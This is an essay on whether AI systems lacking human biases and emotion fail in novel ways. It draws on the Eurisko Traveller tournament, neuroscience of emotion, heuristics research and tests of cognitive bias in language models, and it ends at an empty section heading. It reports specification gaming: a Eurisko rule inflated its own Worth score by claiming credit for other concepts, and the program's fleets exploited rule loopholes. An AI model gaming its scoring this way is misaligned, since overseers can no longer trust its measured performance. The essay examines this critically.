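# Novel failures from AI decision-making that lacks human biases and emotion

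## What is the concern, and what does it assume?

People decide with the help of habit, feeling and quick judgement from experience. These cause errors, many of which psychologists have catalogued, and they also rule out most of the available options, which either never come to mind or feel wrong. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead try out very large numbers of possibilities and keep whatever scores well. The concern is that such systems will find courses of action that work but that no experienced person would have predicted, and that any damage they do will be of a kind nobody knew to look for. Researchers dispute the premise that AI decision-making lacks human biases and emotion, because AI systems differ considerably in how much human judgement they inherit.

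### Eurisko

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, although he had never played it. He designed his fleet of warships with Eurisko, a program he had written to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. The tournament, called Trillion Credit Squadron and held in San Mateo, California, gave each entrant an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules set the prices of armour, engines, fuel and weapons and the trade-offs between them. Lenat won again the next year with a different fleet, under changed rules.

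*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the method. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a sensible-looking starting fleet of twenty large ships, fairly fast and moderately armoured, each with one enormous gun. The program altered this fleet at random, discarded versions that broke the game's rules, and ran simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared winner with loser, generated general rules to explain the difference, and used those that held up to guide the next alterations. Every morning Lenat went through the results, deleting rules he thought mistaken and promoting those he understood and liked. The process took 1,300 hours of computer time. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a report by a journalist who interviewed Lenat, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. That is about eight minutes a battle, within Lenat's range of two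 to thirty.

The final fleet had 96 ships, where most rivals had about twenty. Seventy-five of them were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy destroyed about fifteen of these in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own ships. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and his opponent had one. Most opponents realised they would lose and resigned early. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile type of ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The program had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a very bad fleet and the enemy failed to destroy it in round after round. Since the rules allowed repairs behind the front line, a losing player could leave the little ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and then restart the battle, as often as necessary. Lenat explained this to his opponent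 in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

The game's designers had run their own computer model and concluded that the best fleet was about twenty behemoths, and most entrants had come to much the same view. Lenat thought they were carrying over rules that hold in real warfare, whereas his program had no common-sense knowledge and so had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. He also acknowledged that its discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next power of ten below. Eurisko therefore produced ships that needed 99 crew and carried 101, so that the first hit left 100 and made no difference. Eurisko had explored only the game's rules. Lenat (1983) observed in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, that a discovery program cannot get outside the simulation it learns from: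 given a simulator of Newton's physics, it will rediscover Newton's laws but never reach relativity.

Several details of the legend go beyond the record. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, if less extreme, fleet, so it is not true that no human player would have built one. The title "national champion" is also generous. According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, there were three such tournaments that year and no play-off, and the other two winners had conventional fleets (which the blogger thinks Lenat would have beaten). Neither Lenat's account of the tournaments nor Johnson's mentions the best-known detail, that Eurisko won in 1982 by destroying its own crippled ships. Lenat describes the 1982 fleet as fast, unarmoured and again short of big guns, and reports that his last opponent resigned without firing a shot. The story may have come from a change to the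 rules. Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft among Lenat's files, proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, which would then not count towards the result.

Housman, who ran tournament play, also backs up part of Lenat's story in his draft. He wrote that, against many expectations, missile-armed "rocks" (ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, like most of Lenat's) had won in 1981, and he complained of ships that were impossible to hit and games that ran past 400 turns. The only source for the program's share in the win is Lenat himself, who took 60% of the credit and gave the program 40%, while crediting it with all the innovative designs. Johnson quotes nobody else on the tournament, and the retelling in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which Nick copied out for fellow players in *HG Starships*, also quotes Lenat as its authority.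 Lenat kept the source code to himself, and it surfaced only in 2023, after his death, when a programmer called White_Flame found it in his old Stanford files. White_Flame notes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* how few eyewitnesses there ever were, and reports no attempt to repeat the fleet design, though another enthusiast, seveno4, in *EURISKO*, has published a version of the program that runs. The case is therefore good evidence that a strange fleet beat sensible ones, but weaker evidence that the program came up with it.

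### The argument in five steps

Lenat's explanation of his win contains in miniature an argument that people now make about AI at large:

1. Biases, feelings and intuitions shape what people choose, and which options they consider in the first place.
2. Some AI systems lack them.
3. Such systems therefore reach options that people ignore.
4. Some of these options work, and take people by surprise.
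5. People struggle to check what they did not foresee, so harms go unnoticed.

Several words in this argument have more than one meaning, including "bias". A **cognitive bias** is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter to the choice, such as the wording of a question or an arbitrary number. For example, someone might offer more for a house after hearing a high number drawn at random. In discussions of AI, "bias" more often means social discrimination, the unfair treatment of people according to the group they belong to. Discrimination can occur without a cognitive bias. A hiring program might mark down women because past employers did so, without being swayed by irrelevant wording in their applications.

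Statisticians and computer scientists use the word in another way. **Inductive bias** is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Lenat gives the sequence 1, 1, 8, 1, 27, 1, 64, 1, 125, 1 and asks what follows. Most people who see the pattern will answer 216, because every second term is a 1 and the rest are cubes. Any number could come next, so answering 216 relies on a preference for simple patterns. A learner with no inductive bias could never generalise beyond its examples. Every learning system is therefore biased in this sense, and the five-step argument does not require otherwise.

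**Affect** means feelings and emotions that influence a decision, such as fear, disgust or unease. **Intuition** is fast judgement from experience, without explicit reasoning. People rely on it because it is often right. A person can have a strong intuition about fleet design with little or no emotion.

A **failure mode** is a way in which a system can go wrong. Engineers commonly list a machine's failure modes in advance and score each for likelihood and ease of detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "failure-mode analysis" more loosely, to mean tracing how a first fault could spread past successive safeguards, without the scores. Here, a failure mode counts as novel if people whose experience is with human decision-makers would not look for it.

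Many such failures begin with a **proxy objective**, the measurable score that developers train or instruct a system to maximise in place of what they want. Eurisko kept a number called Worth for each of its rules of thumb, as a proxy for usefulness. Johnson reports that Lenat once saw a new rule's Worth climbing steadily and thought the rule was valuable. But the rule was only looking up the concepts with the highest Worth and entering its own name as their creator. Researchers now call this kind of behaviour specification gaming.

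**Testing** means running a system on chosen cases and counting the failures. **Verification** means showing, by proof or by exhaustive check, that a stated property holds. **Auditing** means examining how and why a system decides as it does, to find problems that nobody listed in advance. In Traveller, you can verify that a fleet is within budget by adding up the price of every ship, and test whether it wins by simulating a hundred battles. An auditor would read the design and ask why a ship that needs 99 crew has 101 aboard. Testers and verifiers have to know beforehand what to look for, which is hard when the strategy is unfamiliar.

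### Three kinds of system

"AI" covers machines that people build in very different ways, and the argument does not fit them all equally well.

The concern fits **search and self-play systems** best. A search program such as Eurisko generates candidates, scores each one against an objective and builds the next candidates from the best. A self-play program typically starts from random moves and plays against copies of itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. It learns without human examples, so it has no human habits to copy, although people still choose the rules and the scoring.

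**Predictors fitted to data** are the programs that read handwriting, label photographs or estimate whether a borrower will repay. Developers collect many examples with the right answer attached, such as scrawled letters that people have identified, and correct the program's wrong guesses until its answers match. The program learns a rule that nobody wrote down. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) pointed out early on that when an image-recognition program mistakes something like television static for a cheetah, its engineers have no list of criteria for "cheetah" to search for the fault. These systems have no fear or disgust, but their labels often come from people and include their errors. The systems also don't devise strategies, since they only choose among the answers on offer. The last step of the argument, about the difficulty of checking, applies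 to them more strongly than the steps about surprising plans.

The hardest case is the **large language model**, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. They then train it to act as an assistant or agent, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a computer can score automatically. The first stage tends to give the model human habits of thought, and researchers have measured human-like biases in such models. Training on scored tasks tends to move the model away from those habits, because it rewards whatever works, as Eurisko's battles did.

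### Where the argument can break

Any one of the five steps can be false even if the others are true. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in arguments for AI catastrophe, evidence for one step is often mistaken for evidence for the whole argument. The same is true of this more modest argument. Eurisko's story is usually told as if it supported every step, but it doesn't.

The claim that people cannot check what they did not foresee does not hold for Lenat's fleet. His opponents checked it at the table with a few calculations and gave up because they had understood it. The organisers understood it well enough to change the rules within a year to exclude most of its odd features. Conditions were favourable, since the rulebook was finite, anyone could read the fleet list, and being surprised meant losing only an afternoon. It would be surprising if checking were as easy where the rules are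 unwritten and the design is a few billion numbers, but we would need evidence from other systems to know.

The claim that some unfamiliar options work is better supported, at least in areas few people have explored. In elementary set theory and number theory, Eurisko found no powerful new rules of thumb specific to those fields. Lenat suspected that so many great minds had already studied them that little remained for a program of this kind to find. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) noted that AM, the mathematical program that preceded Eurisko, had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians. The rules of Traveller, by contrast, were new and artificial, and hardly anyone had explored the strategies they allowed.

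It is also doubtful that freedom from bias is what produces novel strategies. A pocket calculator has no fears or preconceptions, but it doesn't devise strategies. Eurisko began with a thoroughly conventional fleet and moved away from it through random changes, a fast simulator and weeks of computing. A patient person with the same simulator might have moved as far from convention, and the runner-up, by whatever means, got most of the way there. Human judgement also shaped the program, because Lenat pruned its rules each morning according to what he understood and liked. A system without emotions can still take on its maker's tastes through its starting point, its examples or its supervision.

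The remaining claim is that feelings narrow people's choices. Lenat's rivals built the wrong fleet, but there is no evidence in the record that fear, pride or disgust kept them from building the right one. They relied on analogies with real navies, and the designers had a calculation that supported the same choice. They seem to have misapplied experience, which is a failure of intuition. If feeling didn't narrow their choices, its absence from the program doesn't help explain the win.

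## What do emotion and intuition contribute to human decisions?

Neurologists can study whether feelings narrow people's choices by looking at patients whose brain damage has dulled their feelings. The best-known of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes intelligent, successful people who, after such damage, could no longer plan a working day or choose suitable friends and partners, and who often lost money and standing as a result. Their IQ, memory, language and logic remained normal, and in the laboratory they could still recall what they knew about social life. But they showed little emotion in situations where most people would show a lot.

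### Somatic markers

Damasio suspected that the loss of emotion was causing the bad decisions. His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"), which runs as follows:

1. Someone makes a choice, it turns out well or badly, and the outcome sets off an emotion, with changes in the body such as a racing heart.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
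3. When a similar situation comes up, the person pictures the options and their outcomes, and the link revives the bodily state. Sometimes the body really changes. Often, Damasio thinks, the brain areas that monitor the body merely behave as if it had.
4. The revived state marks the pictured outcome as good or bad. The person may notice a gut feeling, or the mark may tilt the choice without their noticing anything.
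5. The person quickly drops the options marked as bad and reasons about the few that are left.

Damasio argues that without markers, all options look nearly equal. The person must then either use logic to work through every pairing of option and outcome, which is slow and ignores past experience, or choose on impulse.

The most doubtful part of Damasio's account is the role it gives the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that the evidence is heavily against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotion, and that in Damasio's account the body becomes involved only after the brain has already evaluated the event. His "as if" route partly meets this objection, since it bypasses the body. The argument about AI depends on whether some feeling of good or bad rules out options before people think about them, and hardly at all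 on whether the signal passes through the body.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The patients' trouble was obvious at home but did not show up in standard tests. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game to detect it. The player gets $2,000 in play money and draws from any of four decks, one card at a time, without knowing that the game will stop after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player learns of only after turning the card.

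| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried every deck, favoured A and B at first, and then switched to C and D. Patient E.V.R. and six others like him kept going back to A and B. Like everyone else, they avoided a deck for a few cards after a heavy loss, but then they returned to it. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played normally, so brain injury in general was not the cause. E.V.R. took the test four times and never improved, whereas healthy players did.

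In 1997 the same group added a measure of skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Healthy players, but not the patients, sweated more before drawing from a bad deck, and apparently did so before they could say which decks were bad. Somatic markers seemed to be guiding people before they knew which decks to avoid.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the players had known so little. The Iowa researchers had paused the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what players knew and how they felt about the game. Such open questions tend to miss things that people know but aren't sure of. At the same points in the game, Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it. At every pause, most of them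 preferred one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Those who were choosing well could nearly always give figures to justify it. If anything, the students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. The players' sweating might therefore result from what they knew. It might also reflect risk. In an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that Maia and McClelland cite, the good decks had the more variable payouts, and players sweated more before choosing those.

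The patients' behaviour also has a rival explanation. Both bad decks look good at first, and one pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250. Someone who forms an early preference and cannot give it up will do badly in this game, whatever their emotional state. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy people.

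In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the 1997 experiment, without patients or skin measurements. The reply is fair, because without those measurements nobody can say whether the students' knowledge or their sweating came first. Some patients also correctly identified the bad decks but still drew from them, so knowing the better option evidently isn't enough to make a person take it. Neither side dwells on the fact that the game presents players with all four options. It can therefore show that feeling helps people choose among options, but not that feeling stops options from coming to mind.

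### Patients who judge and invest differently

If emotion rules out certain acts, people with less of it should accept some that others refuse. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, presented 50 imaginary situations to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Eighteen situations involved no moral question. Eleven were moral but impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar, and a separate group of volunteers rated these as far more emotional.

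The three groups differed only on the personal cases. In those cases, the patients' odds of approving the act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. This difference came entirely from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people, where the patients' odds were 4.7 and 5.4 times as high. In eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act.

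Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on rules they knew explicitly: do not harm people, and save as many as you can. These rules agree in the easy cases but conflict in the hard ones, where most people's horror at the act decides their answer. The study had only six patients, and the differences only just reached statistical significance, but the patients approved more often in all 13 hard cases. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies with similar results in patients with frontal brain injuries or a dementia that affects the same area. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than other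 people and were less willing to harm one person to save several.

These patients still have some emotions, however. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. The damage blunts guilt and compassion but not anger, so a machine with no emotions might not behave as these patients do.

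Having less emotion can also be an advantage. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. A bet was worth $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the dollar, so it made sense to bet every time. Someone who did had only about a 13% chance of ending up with less than $20.

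Fifteen patients with damage to various emotion-related brain areas bet in 83.7% of rounds, compared with 57.6% for nineteen healthy people and 60.7% for seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The groups earned $25.70, $22.80 and $20.07 respectively. Luck exaggerated these differences. Each bet adds 25 cents on average, so the expected earnings at those betting rates were about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The players' choices after a loss are more informative. Healthy people bet in only 40.5% of those rounds, though the coin was no less favourable than before, while the patients with damage to emotion-related areas bet in 85.2%.

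All fifteen of these patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The investors knew the odds, whereas the card players had to discover them, but Shiv and colleagues say they don't know whether this difference explains the results. A willingness to keep taking risks may also simply have made money in one game and lost it in the other. *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making* summarises a trading simulation in which Hinvest and colleagues likewise found that emotion neither helped nor hurt traders overall, because its effect depended on how the market was behaving.

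### What feeling might be for

Researchers still disagree about what emotions are for, as The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* notes. Three proposals are relevant to what a machine without emotions might lack.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, proposed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that emotion is an interruption system. People have many goals but can attend to only a few things at once. Someone planning dinner while crossing the road needs something to interrupt them when a lorry appears. Simon supposed that a noticing process runs alongside whatever the person is doing and suspends the current plan in favour of a new goal when it detects something urgent. On this view, fear serves to stop people from carrying on, so it doesn't have to be good at weighing options.

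The economist Robert Frank argues that emotion is valuable because of how it affects other people. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he imagines a man who owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. Suing to recover it would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so if he is purely self-interested he won't sue, and a thief who knows this can safely take it. But if he is known to fly into a rage when wronged, the thief will expect him to sue even at a loss and will leave the briefcase alone, so the owner never has to sue. Guilt also makes promises more credible, because it leads people to keep them even when they would gain by cheating. This only works if others can recognise these dispositions, so Frank writes at length about signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing.

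The remaining proposal is that feeling removes options from consideration. Most people who are short of money never think of robbing a neighbour, let alone weigh the likely prison sentence. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people whether various events were possible. People were more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they had to answer very quickly than when they had time to think. This is better evidence for the proposal than any card game, because it concerns what people treat as an option at all. But it doesn't show that emotion is what removes the options, since an unemotional habit of obeying rules might produce the same answers.

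### When simple rules beat calculation

Much of what people call intuition consists of rules of thumb, or heuristics. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that these are often quicker and more accurate than fuller calculation. One that he has studied, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative clue and ignores everything else if that clue separates them. For example, someone asked which of two cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football division.

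Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain how ignoring information can help. Apart from random noise that no method can predict, a method's expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here has its statistical meaning, which is how far the average of the method's estimates over many different samples would be from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates would differ from one sample to the next.

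Suppose a baker wants to know how many loaves a new shop will sell on an average day. The true figure is 52. Her rule of thumb is to assume 50, as at her other shops. This is always 2 too low, so its squared error is 4. She could instead average the new shop's own sales. That estimate has no bias, but daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 6 loaves, so its expected squared error after *n* days is its variance, 36/*n*. After four days that is 9, more than twice the error of the rule of thumb. The two methods have equal error after nine days, and after 36 days the average's error has fallen to 1.

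The result also depends on the rule being roughly right. If the new shop sold 60 loaves a day on average, assuming 50 would give a squared error of 100, and even using a single day's sales would do better, with an average squared error of 36. Gigerenzer accepts this. He claims that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment, and that many real environments provide too little data for complicated methods to work.

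In a well-known example from finance, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared fourteen ways of calculating an ideal portfolio with dividing the money equally. None was consistently better than equal division across seven datasets. The paper estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it could be expected to outperform equal division.

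This case for intuition weakens as data become easier to get. Lenat's rivals had far fewer battles to learn from than Eurisko did, so it was reasonable for them to borrow a rule from real navies.

### When formulas beat experts

Psychologists have also compared human judgement with mechanical rules. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies (depending on which ones counted) of predictions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, a statistical formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of studies and experts in only 6–16%. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when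 they had interviewed the person, although one might expect intuition to help most in an interview.

A larger test comes from bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City records from 2008 to 2013, using defendants' ages, charges and criminal histories. In simulations, it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants it rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

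Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and asked whom the algorithm would jail next to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. All these people had gone free, so their behavior was on record. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges. But the headline figures also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar ones who went free, and they come from a simulation, not from courts that used the algorithm.

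The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves. It had learned their general policy without their case-to-case variation. The researchers suggest that a judge's mood, or something striking about a defendant's appearance, may account for the variation. That is a guess, but emotion would be likely to harm decisions through this kind of variation.

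These findings conflict less with Gigerenzer's than they seem to. Many of the formulas that beat experts are very simple, and they do so partly by ignoring some information, as take-the-best does. Their advantage is that they do this consistently. Meehl himself pointed out that formulas can fail in exceptional cases. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. People notice these exceptions, though the record suggests that they also see exceptions where there are none. In all this research, someone had already settled the possible answers and the measure of success, so it shows that machines can be better at predicting, but not that they can safely be left to come up with plans.

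### What a decision-maker without affect gains and loses

The most likely gain is consistency. A decision-maker without emotion should treat the same case the same way on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, and should not turn down a good bet because the last one lost. It should do best where the odds are known or data are plentiful, and where its measure of success captures nearly everything that matters. It should also consider options that people never would, some of which will be good.

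What a machine loses by lacking emotion depends on whether something else can do the same job. Speed is the easiest thing to replace. A person without somatic markers gets bogged down in possibilities, but a computer may be able to work through millions of them. The reasons for rejecting an option are much harder to replace. People turn down a repellent plan without a rule against it, but a machine without affect will reject it only if its objective or instructions count against it. That requires someone to have thought of the harm, or at least of a principle that covers it.

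Emotions can interrupt what a person is doing, and this function is only partly easy to build into machines. Engineers can easily build an alarm that stops a system when the temperature passes a limit, but not one that stops it when something is wrong in a way they never considered. Unease alerts people to such situations, though unreliably, and some researchers want to build a substitute for it into machines.

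Frank's argument could count for or against AI systems that lack emotion. A system that recalculates its interests at every step gives the briefcase thief little reason to fear retaliation. But a system whose program others can inspect could make its threats and promises more believable than a blush makes a person's. Such a system would also carry out a threat it had made by mistake.

The patients' cases can't show how large these losses would be in a machine. The patients had relied on emotion all their lives, and their brains had developed around it before they lost part of it. A machine that never had emotions may have learned other ways to do some of what emotion does for people.

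## Are today's AI systems free of human bias and emotion?

Programs that learn by self-play come closest to being free of human bias and emotion. They have no human games to copy, and their inputs leave little room for the best-known human biases. People may choose differently when the same gamble is described as a chance of winning or as a chance of losing, but a chess program receives every position in the same format. The nearest equivalent would be a Go program that rated a position differently from its mirror image, which is a cognitive bias nobody would look for in a person. Training also gives these programs a kind of intuition, different from a human's, that lets them rate a position quickly based on earlier games.

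Predictors fitted to data pick up whatever patterns are in their examples, so it matters a lot what they are trained to predict. In the New York bail research, the main algorithm was trained on whether released defendants came back to court, which did not push it to copy the judges' mistakes about who was risky. The model trained to imitate the judges could learn those mistakes. A predictor without emotions can also reproduce the effects of human emotions, for instance if the people who labelled its examples were consistently too afraid of a certain kind of defendant.

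Language models are harder to classify, because their early training on human writing tends to give them human habits and their later training can weaken those habits. Nobody can predict which effect will be stronger, so researchers have tested the models directly, mostly with questions borrowed from psychology.

### Early tests

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) tested a model released in 2020 on classic problems from the study of human judgement and found several human-like errors. In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested GPT models on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Earlier GPT models gave the tempting answers, while the newer ChatGPT mostly did not.

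Later work cited in Kraishan (2026), *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, suggests that better training is less likely to end human-like biases than it once seemed. Itzhak and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions can introduce biases it did not have before. Knipper and colleagues tested a wide range of models for eight biases and found answers consistent with them in 18–57% of cases. Malberg and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive evaluation of cognitive biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 30 biases in 200 decision scenarios and reported human-like biases across 20 models.

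### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan examined whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this works like human deliberation, longer reasoning should reduce bias.

Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from Malberg's benchmark, five for each of six biases. Every scenario has a control version and a treatment version. The treatment adds or changes something that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number, and the model answers by picking from 7 or 11 numbered options. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered each version ten times. The reasoning models did so under several different limits on the length of their reasoning, which brought the total to 12,350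 calls. The score for each scenario is

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, so *n* − 1 is the largest possible shift. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen to make the score positive when the model's answer moves in the same direction as people's. Suppose a model's average answer on a seven-point scale rises from 4.0 in the control version to 5.2 in the treatment version. If people's answers also rise, the score is 1.2/6 = 0.2, and if they fall, it is −0.2. A model that ignored the irrelevant detail would score 0.

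| Bias | Pattern in people | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an arbitrary number | +0.163 | Human direction |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
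| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief gets too much weight | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | Past spending leads people to spend more on a failing project | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven models, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 | Absent |

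On a seven-point scale, the anchoring score would be a shift of about one point towards the irrelevant number, and the framing score would be a shift of about two points in the opposite direction from people's. Only these two results hold up reliably across the scenarios. The study used five scenarios for each bias, so the other results could reflect the particular scenarios chosen. Kraishan suggests that the models may have overcorrected because developers train them heavily to give answers that people regard as rational. This explanation is a guess, since the study measured only what the models did.

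The loss-aversion score is hard to interpret for another reason. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised their expected winnings would get a negative score on these scenarios. If so, the unbiased score is negative rather than zero, and the largest reversal in the table may not reflect a bias.

Longer reasoning brought no reliable benefit. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher in the reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that chance could explain. It also did not reliably fall in any model as the reasoning grew longer. However, some models reasoned much less than the limits allowed, and others exceeded them. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens (fragments of text) when it could have used 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore provides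 little evidence about models that reason at great length, and none of its seven models is among the strongest available in late 2026. When the prompt told models to restate every number in the question before answering, the bias fell slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, though five are too few to rule out chance.

### Why the results conflict

The reversals contradict the findings of Malberg and colleagues, whose scenarios Kraishan used. Kraishan offers three possible reasons: the newer study tested newer models, averaged ten answers instead of scoring single ones, and used only a small sample of the scenarios.

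The scoring may be another reason. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) gives Malberg's formula, which measures how far each answer lies from a reference value and subtracts the treatment distance from the control distance. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, and reports applying the benchmark's own values of *k*. Suppose the reference value is 0, *k* is +1, and a model's answer falls from 6 in the control version to 4 in the treatment. Malberg's formula starts from 6 − 4 and gives a positive score, while Kraishan's starts from 4 − 6 and gives a negative one. Unless Kraishan corrected for this, the order of subtraction could explain some of the reversals. The sizes of the shifts would be the same either way, so irrelevant details would still have moved the models' answers.

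Weerasekara and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2024, on nine of Malberg's biases. When the models answered an isolated question, the average size of the bias was between 0.34 and 0.44, out of a maximum of 1. These results cannot settle the matter because they give the size of the biases but not their direction.

Their main finding is that these figures change during a conversation. In seven of the eight models, a single neutral message from the user before the question increased the bias. It rose most in a small Llama model, by about a quarter (from 0.350 to 0.436), and fell by about a quarter in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Weerasekara and colleagues also tried messages that contained biased reasoning, but the models did not pick up the user's particular bias. For example, a user fixated on an arbitrary number was no more likely to produce anchoring in the model than a user with a different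 bias. Tests on isolated questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves in use.

Some of the largest effects come from how the question is laid out. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three older models on opinion questions and found that they chose the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. When the models compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which item came first. Prompts meant to counteract bias greatly reduced the preference for first options but made judgement biases, such as anchoring, slightly worse.

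The evidence that models share a human bias is strongest for anchoring. It appears in the newer models Kraishan tested, and *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found it in much smaller and older ones. In some of its tests, the prompt included a roulette wheel result of 10 or 65, followed by a question about what share of United Nations members belonged to some group of countries. The models mostly gave more weight to high answers after the higher number, as people do, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

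### Moral choices and attitudes to risk

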